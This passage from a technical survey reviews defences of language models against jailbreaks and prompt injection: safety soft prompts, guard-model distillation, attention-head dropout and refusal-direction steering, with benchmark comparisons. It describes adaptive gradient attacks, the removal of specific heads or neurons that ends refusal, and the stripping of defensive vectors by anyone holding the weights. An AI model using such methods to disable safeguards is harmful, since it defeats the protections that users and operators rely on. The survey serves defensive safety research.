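$$\lambda=\frac{\langle A_{\text{safe}},A_{\text{clean}}\rangle}{\lVert A_{\text{clean}}\rVert^2}.$$

Training increases $\lambda$ on harmful requests and holds it near 1 on harmless ones, where the instruction should do nothing. A weight $\rho$ sets the importance of the harmless requests:

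$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}[\lambda^2]+\rho\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}[(1-\lambda^2)^2].$$

An eigenvalue of 1 means "no effect" only if the two vectors point the same way. Dherin and colleagues found that the vectors point in nearly the same direction, with a cosine above 0.9. But at a cosine of 0.9, the instruction would still change the vector by about half its length.

They ran both methods on Gemma 3 1B, a small open-weight model, starting from a one-sentence written instruction. With that sentence, the model complied with 13.8% of harmful test requests and refused 19.6% of harmless ones. They added a weight $\rho$ to DRO as well and tried 16 values for each method. They also saved many versions of each soft prompt during training.

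On validation data, 137 versions of DRO and 11 of the Safety Operator beat the written instruction on both measures. On new test data, 88 of the 137 DRO versions (64.2%) and 10 of the 11 Safety Operator versions (90.9%) still did. Dherin and colleagues conclude that their method, the Safety Operator, generalises more reliably, but five of its 11 versions are neighbouring snapshots from a single training run, so the effective sample is smaller than 11.

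DRO also scored better. One version complied with 8.9% of harmful requests and refused 10.7% of harmless ones, compared with 10.0% and 15.6% for the best Safety Operator version. A developer who checks candidates on fresh data before release would probably choose DRO. However, DRO was sensitive to $\rho$. At $\rho=0$ the model refused 61.5% of harmless requests, and at values of 500 and above it complied with more harmful requests than it did under the written instruction. Published DRO weights both kinds of request equally, which corresponds to $\rho=1$, which was not tested.

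The same paper directly compares vectors with words. The Safety Operator's loss, applied to a suffix of ten real tokens, cut compliance by 2.8 points and needless refusals by 3.6 in the best case. Training the whole instruction as free vectors cut them by 3.9 and 4.0. Given the wide margins of error, free vectors did little better than real tokens.

The soft prompts and token suffixes differed more on unfamiliar requests. All 11 soft prompts reduced compliance on AdvBench, from 16.0% to a median of 11.9%, while the token suffixes reached a median of 15.1%. On XSTest, which includes harmless requests that sound dangerous, the soft prompts raised needless refusals from 44.1% to a median of 52.9%, and the suffixes lowered them to 41.0%. Needless refusals rose more with longer soft prompts. When Dherin and colleagues trained all the vectors of an instruction of about 380 tokens, six of the eight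 versions refused between 17 and 45 percentage points more harmless requests than the written original.

All these figures are for undisguised harmful requests, so the paper's "attack success rate" does not measure resistance to jailbreaks.

A fixed soft prompt puts the same vectors before every message, harmless or not. *Sysformer* (2025) instead trains a small module that adapts the system prompt's embeddings to each message. *Dynamic Deep Prompt Optimization for Defending Against Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs* (2026) also generates vectors for each message but inserts them at an intermediate layer, so it acts partly on the residual stream.

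### Distilling a guard model into 100 vectors

Many operators pair their chatbot with a *guard model*, a second language model that reads each answer and replaces it with a stock refusal if it looks unsafe. Running two models uses a lot of a phone's computing resources. In *Distilling Safe LLM Systems via Soft Prompts for On Device Settings* (2026), Alfarra, Pinneri and colleagues at the chipmaker Qualcomm trained a soft prompt of 100 vectors to make one model behave like the pair.

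Suppose the chatbot drafts an answer $y$ to a request $x$ with probability $p(y\mid x)$, and the guard gives the draft a probability $s(x,y)$ of being safe. The user receives $z$, which is either the draft or the stock refusal $y_{\text{ref}}$. The pair therefore produces answers with the distribution

$$p^*(z\mid x)=\sum_y p(y\mid x)\Big[s(x,y)\,\mathbf{1}[z=y]+\big(1-s(x,y)\big)\,\mathbf{1}[z=y_{\text{ref}}]\Big].$$

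Let $q_P(z\mid x)$ be the distribution of the chatbot alone with soft prompt $P$. Training should bring it as close as possible to $p^*$ in *total variation distance*, which is half the sum of the differences in probability over all possible answers:

$$P^*=\arg\min_P\;\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac12\sum_z\big|p^*(z\mid x)-q_P(z\mid x)\big|\right].$$

This distance is useful because it limits how much the two systems' average scores can differ on any bounded rating of their answers, such as a safety rating. If the distance is 0.05 for some request and scores run from −1 to 1, the average scores for that request differ by at most 0.1.

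There are too many possible answers to sum over, so training uses samples. The original chatbot drafts an answer and the guard rates it. Training raises the probability of the draft if the guard approves it, and the probability of the refusal if it doesn't. Training stops raising either probability once it reaches the guard's own. This method is a substitute for measuring the true distance, so the guarantee doesn't cover how close the finished model came.

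Alfarra and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts and tested four models with one to three billion weights, compressed to 4 bits per weight. Their safety score is the share of answers that Llama Guard 3 8B, a larger model from the same family as the guard used in training, classifies as safe. On 400 harmful requests from HarmBench, Llama 3 1B scored 71% alone and 99% with its guard, which more than doubled the computation. The soft prompt raised the scores of two of the larger models by 20%, while adding about 10% to computation and under 1% to memory use.

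The measured gain depends strongly on the judge. Granite Guardian, a judge from a different family, rated 92.3% of Llama 3 1B's answers safe without the soft prompt and 98.3% with it, so the soft prompt had little room to improve the score.

The protection also made performance on ordinary tasks worse. On a phone, success at following checkable instructions (IFEval) fell from 68.9% to 65.4%, and accuracy on school mathematics (GSM8K) fell from 52.5% to 48.5%. Llama 3 3B refused 36.1% of safe requests, up from 27.3% and almost the same as with the guard model. A version trained with Kullback–Leibler divergence as the distance measure had similar safety scores and did slightly better on IFEval, but refused 84.6% of safe requests.

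### Soft prompts, LoRA and steering with one objective

The same objective can be used to train other components, so Alfarra and colleagues also applied it to LoRA matrices and a steering vector. They tested Llama 3 1B and 3B with seven learning rates, which set the size of the training steps. Soft prompts gave the largest safety gain every time, and the largest gap to LoRA was more than 20 points. Steering made the smaller model slightly safer and the larger one less safe.

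This comparison is fairer than most, but its conditions favor soft prompts. To match the parameter count of the soft prompt's 100 vectors, the experiment limited LoRA to rank 2 or 3, far below common practice. *Constitutional adapters* (Lowet and Kurzeja, 2026) got useful protection from rank 4 with a different training method. The steering vector was a single vector after layer 13, with about a hundredth as many parameters as the soft prompt. The result is therefore good evidence about very small interventions on small, compressed models, but weak evidence about the levels in general.

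The comparison also did not include an adaptive attack. Alfarra and colleagues tested the soft prompt on Llama 3 3B against one well-known role-play jailbreak, where it raised the share of safe answers from 37% to 77%. They expect that a strong attacker with access to the model's weights could still bypass the soft prompt.

### An adaptive test on prompt injection

A soft prompt against prompt injection has been tested with an adaptive attack. In *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained five vectors on ordinary tasks, half of which contained planted instructions that the model should ignore. Across four models with seven or eight billion weights, static injections in a set of 31,000 tasks then succeeded 0.24% of the time, compared with more than 11% with written warnings.

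Unlike DRO's vectors, these are far from the vector of any word. In Llama 3.1 8B, the absolute values of the numbers in a word's vector add up to 34 on average, against 4,332 for a trained vector. An attacker therefore cannot type a copy, which prevents the forgery that weakens delimiters, but other text can still override the vectors' effect.

In the adaptive test, the attacker knew the weights and the five vectors and used gradients to search for a string that would make the model obey the planted instruction. The average ASR was 95.2% without a defence and 48.8% with the vectors. A written reminder did not help (98%). Wording optimised by another language model lowered the ASR to 69% but made the model considerably less useful.

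Chen and colleagues also trained the model's weights with the same data and loss, either through LoRA or in full. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) of the adaptive attack.

| Model | No defence | Five vectors | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 94.7% | 37.5% | 4.8% | 2.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96.2% | 24.6% | 10.1% | 17.3% |
| Falcon 3 7B | 94.2% | 59.4% | 73.1% | 48.8% |
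| Qwen 2.5 7B | 95.7% | 73.6% | 65.4% | 46.2% |

Full fine-tuning beat the soft prompt on every model and LoRA beat it on three, the reverse of Alfarra and colleagues' ranking. A likely reason is that LoRA trained about 27 million parameters here, while the soft prompt had about 20,000. Learning rates may also matter, since the lowest one Alfarra and colleagues tried for LoRA was nearly four times the one used here.

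The average attack success rate falls from written prompts to soft prompts to weights, as expected if deeper interventions are harder to evade. But the number of trained values rises in the same order, so the experiment cannot show whether depth or the number of trained values explains the trend. The attack also used only one search method and one short target reply. Nasr and colleagues used a wider range of attacks, but none of the 12 defenses they attacked used a soft prompt.

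The five vectors did less well on some unfamiliar tasks. When Qwen 2.5 had to call software tools, they cut the success rate of static injections only from 23.5% to 15.8%, while LoRA cut it to 2.1%. Papers also disagree about how much the vectors reduce usefulness. On SEP, a set of tasks with planted instructions, Chen and colleagues measured a loss of at most 3.6 points on any model. *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports a 36-point loss on SEP and only a halving of the ASR on another benchmark. The two papers may measure usefulness differently, but the gap is still large enough to matter.

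### What remains untested

Chen and colleagues say their vectors do not apply to jailbreaks. The papers on DRO, the Safety Operator and guard distillation do not test jailbreaks designed to defeat their finished vectors, so it is unknown how well a safety soft prompt resists a determined user.

None of the four papers tests its vectors after fine-tuning either. Fine-tuning would probably make them somewhat less effective, because they are trained to fit one set of weights and fine-tuning changes those weights. A provider could retrain the vectors afterwards. Training took Chen and colleagues an hour on four graphics processors, but nobody has shown how often retraining would be necessary.

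Anyone who holds the weights can remove the soft prompt's vectors or supply others, including vectors optimised to bypass safety training. *Adaptive Prompt Embedding Optimization for LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes an attack of this kind, and researchers have also used such attacks on circuit breakers. Guard distillation is especially exposed because it is meant for models that run on the user's own phone.

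## Safety training spread across attention heads

Unlike soft prompts, interventions on attention heads change the model's own computation. Llama 3 8B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers. If ordinary safety training leaves its refusals dependent on a few dozen of them, a jailbreak only has to disturb those few. *Attention Head-level Dropout* trains the model to refuse while random sets of heads are switched off, in the hope that its refusals won't depend on any small group.

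### Measuring a head's part in refusal

To find out how much an attention head contributes to refusal, researchers disable it, rerun a harmful request and measure how far the probability of a refusal drops. Generating and judging a full answer for each of a thousand heads takes a lot of computing, so they usually use a score that needs only a single pass through the model.

Zhou, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Attention Heads in Large Language Model Safety*, introduced an early score of this kind, the *Safety Head Important Score* or *Ships*. For a harmful request $q$ and a head $h$,

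$$\mathrm{Ships}(q,h)=D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\mid q;\theta)\;\|\;p(\cdot\mid q;\theta\setminus h)\big).$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\theta\setminus h$ for the same weights with head $h$ silenced. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far silencing the head shifts the model's predictions, and is zero if they stay the same. The score counts shifts in any direction, including towards firmer refusal. But Zhou and colleagues argue that a safety-trained model already refuses harmful requests in much the same words each time, so a large shift is probably away from refusal.

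To check this, the researchers silenced the highest-scoring attention head for each request. The average attack success rate rose from 4% to 64% on Llama 2 and from 27% to 55% on Vicuna, both models from 2023. Llama 2's scores on five tests of ordinary ability fell only slightly.

The effect depended heavily on how Zhou and colleagues silenced the head. An attention head weights each earlier token, then writes a result into the residual stream. They either made the weights equal across all earlier tokens or shrank the result almost to zero. When they chose heads for their importance across a set of requests, equalizing the weights raised Llama 2's ASR on JailbreakBench by an average of 63 percentage points, while shrinking the result did not raise it. The two methods also selected largely different heads, so two papers that both "remove safety heads" may be changing the model in quite different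 ways.

### How the training works

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads*, used a different score. They took the refusal direction $r$ and measured how much each head writes along it at the last token of the request. If $O_h$ is the output of head $h$, its score is

$$s_h=\frac{|O_h\cdot r|}{\lVert r\rVert}.$$

Researchers ranked the attention heads by importance separately for each of 50 harmful requests and switched off the highest-ranked ones. With 50 heads off, about 5% of the total, Llama 3 gave detailed answers to requests it had refused. Jailbreaks had a similar effect without modifying the model. The eight most important heads had a lower combined score on jailbreak prompts than on the same requests stated plainly.

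Their remedy borrows *dropout*, an established technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. On harmful examples, every head in every layer has a probability $\beta$ of being silent, and the software scales up the heads that remain:

$$\tilde{O}_h=\frac{m_h}{1-\beta}\,O_h,\qquad m_h=\begin{cases}1 & \text{with probability } 1-\beta,\\ 0 & \text{with probability } \beta.\end{cases}$$

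Huang and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.5, so about half the heads are turned off at any training step and the outputs of the others are doubled. The doubling keeps each head's average contribution the same. Without it, later layers would be trained on a weaker signal than they receive in use, when all the heads are on.

If refusal depended on three particular heads, all three would be active in only one training step in eight. In most of the other steps, the model would fail to refuse, and training would adjust the active heads until they could produce the refusal themselves. Over many steps, the model does best if many heads carry the refusal signal.

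The training examples are 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, each paired with the model's own original answer. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=0.2\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[-\log p_{\beta=0.5}(y\mid x)\big]+0.8\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[-\log p_{\beta=0}(y\mid x)\big].$$

The answers used in training are the model's own, so the training teaches it to give its existing refusals with half its attention heads missing and is not meant to teach new ones. The harmless examples use no dropout and are meant to preserve the model's ordinary ability. The training changes the model's weights, so users run the finished model like any other.

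### Results on four models

Huang and colleagues tested four models from 2023 and 2024, each with seven or eight billion weights. Two of the four attacks are versions of AutoDAN, which evolves readable jailbreak text with a genetic algorithm. SI-GCG searches for an adversarial string of tokens, and the fourth uses random search guided by the model's token probabilities. Llama Guard 3 judged the answers. Each cell shows the figure before training, then after.

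| Model | AutoDAN-GA | AutoDAN-HGA | SI-GCG | Random search | MMLU accuracy | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 38%, 0.7% | 71%, 0% | 80%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 46.4%, 45.6% | 79.1%, 81.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100%, 0% | 100%, 1.3% | 74%, 0% | 100%, 0% | 65.0%, 63.8% | 62.6%, 60.2% |
| Qwen 7B | 100%, 0% | 100%, 2% | 81%, 0% | 100%, 2% | 54.2%, 53.2% | 54.3%, 54.2% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 100%, 0.7% | 100%, 21% | 75%, 8% | 100%, 4% | 69.9%, 70.0% | 14.5%, 13.3% |

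The training reduced capability only slightly. The largest fall across seven tests was 2.5 points, for Llama 2 on a set of science questions. Over-refusal also hardly changed, although the harmless requests were chosen to look harmful, and three of the models already refused more than half of them. Qwen 2, which refused the fewest, also remained the most vulnerable after training.

When Huang and colleagues repeated the head-removal test, harmful output rose much more gradually than before, which is direct evidence that refusal had spread to more heads. It is less clear that this spreading explains the fall in ASR. They reported comparisons only with the original models, and a model trained on the same 256 harmful examples without dropout might also have resisted these attacks better.

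They also ran each attack's published code without redesigning it for their defence. The random-search attack, which they call "adaptive", adapts to the model under attack but not to this kind of training. Most of the defences that Nasr and colleagues broke had also reported attack success rates near zero, so the rates after training probably understate how often a determined attacker would succeed.

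### Repairing a few heads instead

The opposite approach is to repair the heads that let a known attack through. Park, Park and Kang (2025) did this in *ASGuard* for an attack that makes a small grammatical change to a harmful request. They compared the model's internal computation when the attack worked and when it failed, and looked for heads that mattered only when it worked. Deleting those heads reduced the attack success rate on Llama 3.1 8B only from 42% to 29%.

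They did better by training multipliers for each of these heads, one for each number in the head's output. With the multipliers in place, they fine-tuned the model's weights on examples of refusal, then removed the multipliers. This is meant to teach the model to refuse without relying on the weak heads. The ASR fell to 8%, and accuracy on MMLU stayed at 68.2%.

However, ASGuard raised over-refusal from 28.9% to 66.8% on Llama and from 12.9% to 70.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B. Ordinary fine-tuning on refusals could reduce Llama's ASR further, to 3%, but the model then refused 80.3% of the harmless requests. ASGuard therefore improves the trade-off between safety and usefulness but does not remove it. Huang and colleagues' method did not raise over-refusal in this way on the same kind of requests, but they used different models and attacks, so we can't tell from these results which method is better.

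### How concentrated is refusal?

The case for spreading refusal across heads is based on the assumption that it depends on only a few of them. Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, tested this on three models, including the same Llama 3 8B, and found nearly the opposite. They silenced up to 20 heads in each model and gave it 50 harmful requests. No model complied with more than one request it had previously refused, and Llama 3 had refused 49. Silencing 20 random heads turned no refusals into compliance.

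They had chosen heads by how strongly each attends to the system prompt while the model writes its answer. This is reasonable if refusal comes from reading the operator's instructions, but safety training also puts refusal into the weights, so a head can contribute to refusal without attending to the system prompt. Huang and colleagues used no system prompt, so the refusals they studied could not have come from one.

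A third experiment produced a much larger effect with fewer heads. In *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, Yin, Han and Li (2026) looked for heads that normally support refusal but become weaker when a jailbreak succeeds. Suppressing eight of them raised Llama 3's attack success rate (ASR) from 0% to 95%, while suppressing 21 random heads raised it to only 4%.

| Experiment on Llama 3 8B | Basis for choosing heads | Heads affected | Result |
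|---|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Output along the refusal direction, ranked for each request | About 50 | Model complies |
| Srivastava and Panda | Attention to the system prompt, averaged over requests | Up to 20 | At most 1 of 49 refusals lost |
| Yin, Han and Li | Support for refusal that weakens under jailbreaks | 8 | ASR of 95% |

These results are compatible. Of the 20 heads that Srivastava and Panda removed from Llama 3, nine are in the first layer, while Huang and colleagues' most important heads are mainly in the middle and upper layers. The two experiments therefore removed mostly different heads, and different numbers of them. Yin, Han and Li pushed their heads' outputs away from refusal rather than just silencing them, which would do more damage even if the heads were the same.

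A fair test would remove equal numbers of heads under each ranking and use the same requests and judge, but none of these papers does that. So far, there is good evidence that some small groups of heads matter a great deal to refusal, and that attention to the system prompt is a poor way to find them.

Srivastava and Panda also found that manipulating attention was more damaging than deleting heads, with an ASR of 30% on Llama 3.

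Refusal also depends on components other than attention heads. In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) used optimisation to search Llama 3.1 8B for the smallest set of components whose removal would end its refusals. When they searched only among whole heads, removing 8.89% of them (about 91) raised the ASR to 60.2% and lowered MMLU accuracy by ten points. When they searched among neurons, which are much smaller units, removing 0.32% raised the ASR to 96.1% and lowered accuracy by about half as much. Spreading refusal across heads may therefore still leave it dependent on a small set of components elsewhere in the network, though only someone with the weights could remove them directly.

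### Heads that work against refusal

Some heads make a model less likely to refuse. *The Struggle Between Continuation and Refusal* (2026) reports that silencing certain heads in Llama 2 lowered the attack success rate, while silencing others raised it. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) reports that fully removing selected heads reduced compliance with jailbreaks and mostly preserved behaviour on harmless prompts, while only weakening them had small and inconsistent effects.

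Huang and colleagues' score cannot distinguish such heads from those that support refusal, because it does not account for the sign of the output. Their dropout also turns off both kinds at random.

In *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025) found heads of this kind in *reasoning models*, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. They trained a simple classifier to predict from the residual stream whether a model would refuse, then applied it at every token of the reasoning. In models with weak safety training, the predicted probability of refusal rose as the model worked through a harmful request, stayed high, and then fell sharply at the last few tokens before the answer. Models with better safety training showed little or no drop.

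To find the cause, they took what each head wrote at the point of collapse and ran it through the classifier alone. If $\Delta_h$ is that contribution, the head's score is

$$s_h=w^\top\Delta_h+b,$$

where $w$ and $b$ come from the classifier. A small number of heads, mostly in the deeper layers, had strongly negative scores. Yin, Leong and colleagues call them *refusal suppression heads*. Silencing 3% of the identified heads brought the rate of harmful output below 10%. For comparison, two of the models in the study, both distilled from DeepSeek-R1, gave harmful answers to 31% and 32% of the requests in JailbreakBench before any change.

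The paper describes the limits of this defence. A head's output can serve several purposes, so silencing it may damage unrelated abilities. Other parts of the network may compensate for the missing head, and existing software for running models does not support this kind of change. Silencing many heads can also make the output collapse, so the tests of actual answers silenced at most 3% of heads. The analysis leaves out the feed-forward blocks.

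Yin, Leong and colleagues recommend fine-tuning on the examples where the predicted refusal drops most. With 700 such examples, the two distilled models' rates on JailbreakBench fell to 5% and 3%, and their accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell by one point or less. Training on all 40,000 examples reduced the rates further, to 2.5% and 1%, but lowered accuracy by two or more points.

### Unfamiliar inputs

Huang and colleagues trained on harmful instructions without adding any of the attacks they later tested, and took the test requests from a different source. The low rates after training are therefore some evidence that the protection carries over to unfamiliar prompts. Huang and colleagues did not test other languages, long conversations or agents that use tools. On Llama 3.1, ASGuard's training on one attack also reduced the success rates of two others, from 15% to 1% and from 30% to 13%.

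There is some reason to expect protection at this level to generalise. Yin, Han and Li found that a second group of heads, in the middle layers, kept responding to harmful content even when a jailbreak got the model to answer. They used signals of this kind to build a detector that needs no further training. On ten sets of harmful and harmless inputs, its F1 score for Llama 3 was 0.888, compared with 0.797 for the model's own refusals (F1 combines missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is perfect). The detector has not been tested against an attacker who also tries to hide those signals.

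### Fine-tuning

None of the experiments on Attention Head-level Dropout fine-tuned the model again after this training, so the method's resistance to fine-tuning attacks is unknown. Spreading safety across many heads might help if later training damaged only a few of them. But fine-tuning can change every head at once, and an attacker's examples would push all of them towards compliance.

The closest evidence concerns whole layers. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates*, fine-tuned six models on harmful examples, then copied internal states from each original model into the fine-tuned one, layer by layer, to see where refusal came back. Next, they froze every layer up to that depth (18 of 32 in Llama 3.1) and repeated the attack. Training the remaining layers on 100 harmful examples still cut the models' refusal rate on harmful requests from more than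 90% to at most 3%.

Freezing helped against small amounts of harmful data. It protected Llama 3.1 after ten harmful examples but failed by 25. When 5% of the training data was harmful, the model still refused 74% to 92% of harmful requests. A provider could use freezing to guard against accidental contamination, but an attacker can supply more harmful examples.

Lee and colleagues also tried to repair models after an attack that changed only the attention weights. Removing the two largest components of the change restored refusal in four models. On Llama 3.1, an attacker who knew about the repair defeated it.

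Benign fine-tuning does less damage. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, LoRA training for helpfulness reduced the share of harmless answers on AdvBench from 95.0% to 89.3%. When they used their map of safety components to decide which weights to train, the share stayed at about 94%. According to the paper's abstract, the safety components were left out of this training, but according to its method section, they were the only components trained.

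## Refusal steering in the residual stream

An operator can steer the residual stream instead of changing the attention heads that write to it. Steering adds little computation, and the operator can adjust it or switch it off at any time. The hard part is making the model refuse harmful requests without also refusing ordinary ones.

### Finding the refusal direction

Arditi and colleagues introduced the refusal direction in 2024, in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*. Researchers run a model on a set of harmful instructions $\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}$ and a set of harmless ones $\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}$, and record the residual stream $h_\ell(x)$ at the last token of each. They then subtract one average from the other:

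$$v_\ell=\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmful}}}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal{D}_{\text{harmless}}}h_\ell(x).$$

This *difference of means* gives a candidate vector for each layer. The researchers try the candidates on further requests and keep the one that controls refusal best. They divide it by its length to get the refusal direction $d$.

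Arditi and colleagues found that adding this direction makes a model refuse even harmless requests, and that removing it makes the model comply with harmful ones. The direction therefore helps cause refusal. Later studies cited by Li and colleagues found that several directions contribute, so a single direction is only an approximation.

Other researchers build the vector from different comparisons. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) compares requests the model refuses with requests it answers. *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering* (Lee, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) takes 100 harmless instructions, attaches the opening words of either a refusal or a helpful answer, and finds the main direction in which the two groups differ. Lee, Padhi and colleagues' vector should mostly reflect whether the model is refusing, while Arditi and colleagues' vector may also reflect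 whether the request is harmful.

### Adding and amplifying

*Constant steering* adds the same vector to every activation, whatever the request, so that $h'=h+\lambda d$.

*Amplification* adds an amount proportional to the signal already there:

$$h'=h+a\,d\,(d^\top h).$$

Suppose the residual stream held only two numbers and the refusal direction were $d=(0,1)$, so that the second number was the refusal signal. Adding $2d$ turns $(3,4)$ into $(3,6)$ and $(3,0)$ into $(3,2)$. Amplifying by $a=0.5$ increases the refusal signal by half, which also turns $(3,4)$ into $(3,6)$ but leaves $(3,0)$ unchanged because its refusal signal is zero.

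Constant steering pushes the model towards refusing a request even if the model detected no harm in it. Amplification avoids this, but it cannot help when a jailbreak has removed the refusal signal.

### Steering only when a condition holds

*Conditional Activation Steering* (CAST), Lee and colleagues' method, uses a second vector to decide when to steer. This condition vector $c$ represents a kind of request. To find one for harmful requests in general, the researchers had a model write 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a harmless instruction, and took the main direction of difference, averaging over all the tokens of each prompt. With $v$ as the refusal vector, the rule is

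$$h'=h+f\,\alpha v,\qquad f=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \mathrm{sim}(h,\mathrm{proj}_c h)>\theta,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\mathrm{proj}_c h$ is the part of $h$ that lies along $c$, and "sim" is the cosine of the angle between two vectors. The rule measures how much of the activation lies along the condition vector and steers only when the result is above the threshold $\theta$. At some layers, steering below the threshold works better, so a search picks the layer, the threshold and whether to steer above or below it. Operators can combine conditions, for example to refuse both hate speech and adult content, or reverse one, so that a legal assistant refuses everything except legal questions.

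According to *C-ΔΘ* (2026), the released code runs the check only while the model reads the prompt. If the prompt passes, nothing stops an answer that turns harmful halfway through.

### Steering with a null space

AlphaSteer multiplies the activation by a matrix that should produce the refusal vector for a harmful request and zero for a harmless one, and it uses no threshold.

To build it, Sheng and colleagues collect activations from many harmless requests as the columns of a matrix $H_b$. They then find its *null space*, the directions in which none of these activations has any component. The eigenvectors of $H_bH_b^\top$ with eigenvalue zero span this space. With those eigenvectors as the columns of $U$, the matrix $P=UU^\top$ keeps only the part of an activation in the null space, so $Ph=0$ for every harmless activation $h$ in the collection.

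A second matrix, $M$, turns whatever is left of a harmful activation into the refusal vector. If $H_m$ holds the harmful activations and every column of $R$ is a copy of the refusal vector, $M$ solves a least-squares problem:

$$\min_M\;\lVert MPH_m-R\rVert^2+\alpha\lVert MP\rVert^2.$$

The second term keeps the entries small to prevent overfitting. The problem has an exact solution, so it needs no gradual training. In use, the steered activation is

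$$h'=h+\lambda MPh.$$

In the two-number example, suppose that all harmless activations look like $(3,0)$, a harmful one is $(3,4)$ and the refusal vector is $(0,2)$. The null space is the vertical direction. $P$ maps $(3,4)$ to $(0,4)$, and $M$ halves that to $(0,2)$. Adding this to the harmful activation gives $(3,6)$, while the harmless one stays at $(3,0)$, as with amplification. With thousands of dimensions, AlphaSteer is more flexible than amplification because it can detect harm along one direction and add refusal along another.

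The guarantee for harmless requests does not hold exactly. Sheng and colleagues treat a chosen share of the smallest eigenvalues as zero, so harmless activations keep a small component in the approximate null space, and steering still shifts them slightly. The shift may be larger for harmless requests unlike those in the collection.

### How the three methods compare

Sheng and colleagues tested all three methods on the same models with seven well-known jailbreaks, each applied to 100 harmful questions. They report the share of attacks that failed, which the table converts to an ASR. "Harmless requests answered" is measured on XSTest, whose safe requests sound dangerous, and "school mathematics" is accuracy on GSM8K.

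| Model | Measure | No steering | Constant | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | ASR | 52.0% | 0% | 19.4% | 8.1% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 92.4% | 4.0% | 90.0% | 91.2% |
| | School mathematics | 81% | 65% | 0% | 84% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | ASR | 79.4% | 0% | 32.7% | 2.7% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 97.2% | 71.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| | School mathematics | 96% | 1% | 0% | 95% |
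| Gemma 2 9B | ASR | 75.3% | 0.6% | 27.0% | 1.8% |
| | Harmless requests answered | 82.0% | 6.0% | 76.4% | 79.2% |
| | School mathematics | 79% | 0% | 0% | 79% |

Constant steering stopped almost every attack, but at this strength it made the models nearly useless. AlphaSteer stopped most attacks and made the models only slightly less useful. Its weakest result was on Llama, where 37% of requests written in cipher still succeeded.

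CAST's zeros in mathematics are surprising, because it answered most of the harmless requests that sound dangerous. Sheng and colleagues believe that its condition mistook the mathematics problems for harmful requests. However, they were testing a rival's method, and other researchers got better results from it. In *Detecting What Queries Seek*, Luo, Wei and Zhao (2026) tested CAST on three newer models against five jailbreaks, and it cut the average ASR from at least 33.6% to between 1.4% and 7.8%. Accuracy on GSM8K fell from 84.7% to 24.7% on Gemma 3 4B, but by only 4.3 points on Qwen3 8B and 0.3 on Phi-4-mini, so the failure at mathematics seems to depend on how well the condition fits a particular model. In one case, CAST refused to work out how many grams of chips a person could eat within a calorie limit.

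Luo and colleagues suspect that the residual stream is a poor place to check the condition, because it mixes information from every earlier layer and token. Their method still adds the refusal vector to the stream, but it uses the output of a feed-forward block to decide when to do so. On Gemma 3 4B, it reduced the attack success rate to 2.6% and kept GSM8K accuracy at 84.3%.

### Rewordings and harmless neighbours

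AlphaSteer did less well when other researchers tested it. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) starts with 50 requests per model that the model had answered harmfully. It adds 19 variants of each, including paraphrases, misspellings and translations into French and Spanish. It also adds ten similar but harmless requests, half with the structure of the original and half with its alarming words. A steering method should make the model refuse the harmful variants and still answer the harmless requests.

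The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B. AdaSteer is another method, which adjusts the strength of steering to how harmful a request appears.

| Steering | Harmful requests refused | Harmless neighbours answered | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2% | 97.1% | 68.3% |
| Constant | 88.4% | 47.8% | 62.1% |
| CAST | 81.5% | 70.8% | 68.2% |
| AdaSteer | 88.5% | 65.3% | 62.5% |
| AlphaSteer | 87.7% | 73.8% | 65.8% |

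CAST barely lowered the model's MMLU score, but the model wrongly refused more than a quarter of the harmless requests that resembled harmful ones. AlphaSteer's wrong refusals on this model mostly involved requests that shared a harmful request's structure, such as its multiple-choice format, but not its harmful content.

On the other three models, AlphaSteer spared at least 94% of the harmless neighbours. But it caught fewer harmful requests on two of them (65.8% on Gemma 3 4B and 73.2% on Mistral 7B), and MMLU accuracy fell by about ten points on both. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025), which introduces a competing method, also reports that AlphaSteer lowers MMLU accuracy, especially on Qwen 2.5 7B, where Sheng and colleagues had found almost no loss. Canesse and colleagues point out that all these methods are sensitive to their settings, and each group chose its own. AlphaSteer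 still offers a better trade-off than constant steering in every comparison, but it probably reduces general performance more than the original paper suggests.

### Jailbreaks that look harmless inside the model

None of these comparisons includes an attack adapted to the steering, and none of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked was a steering method.

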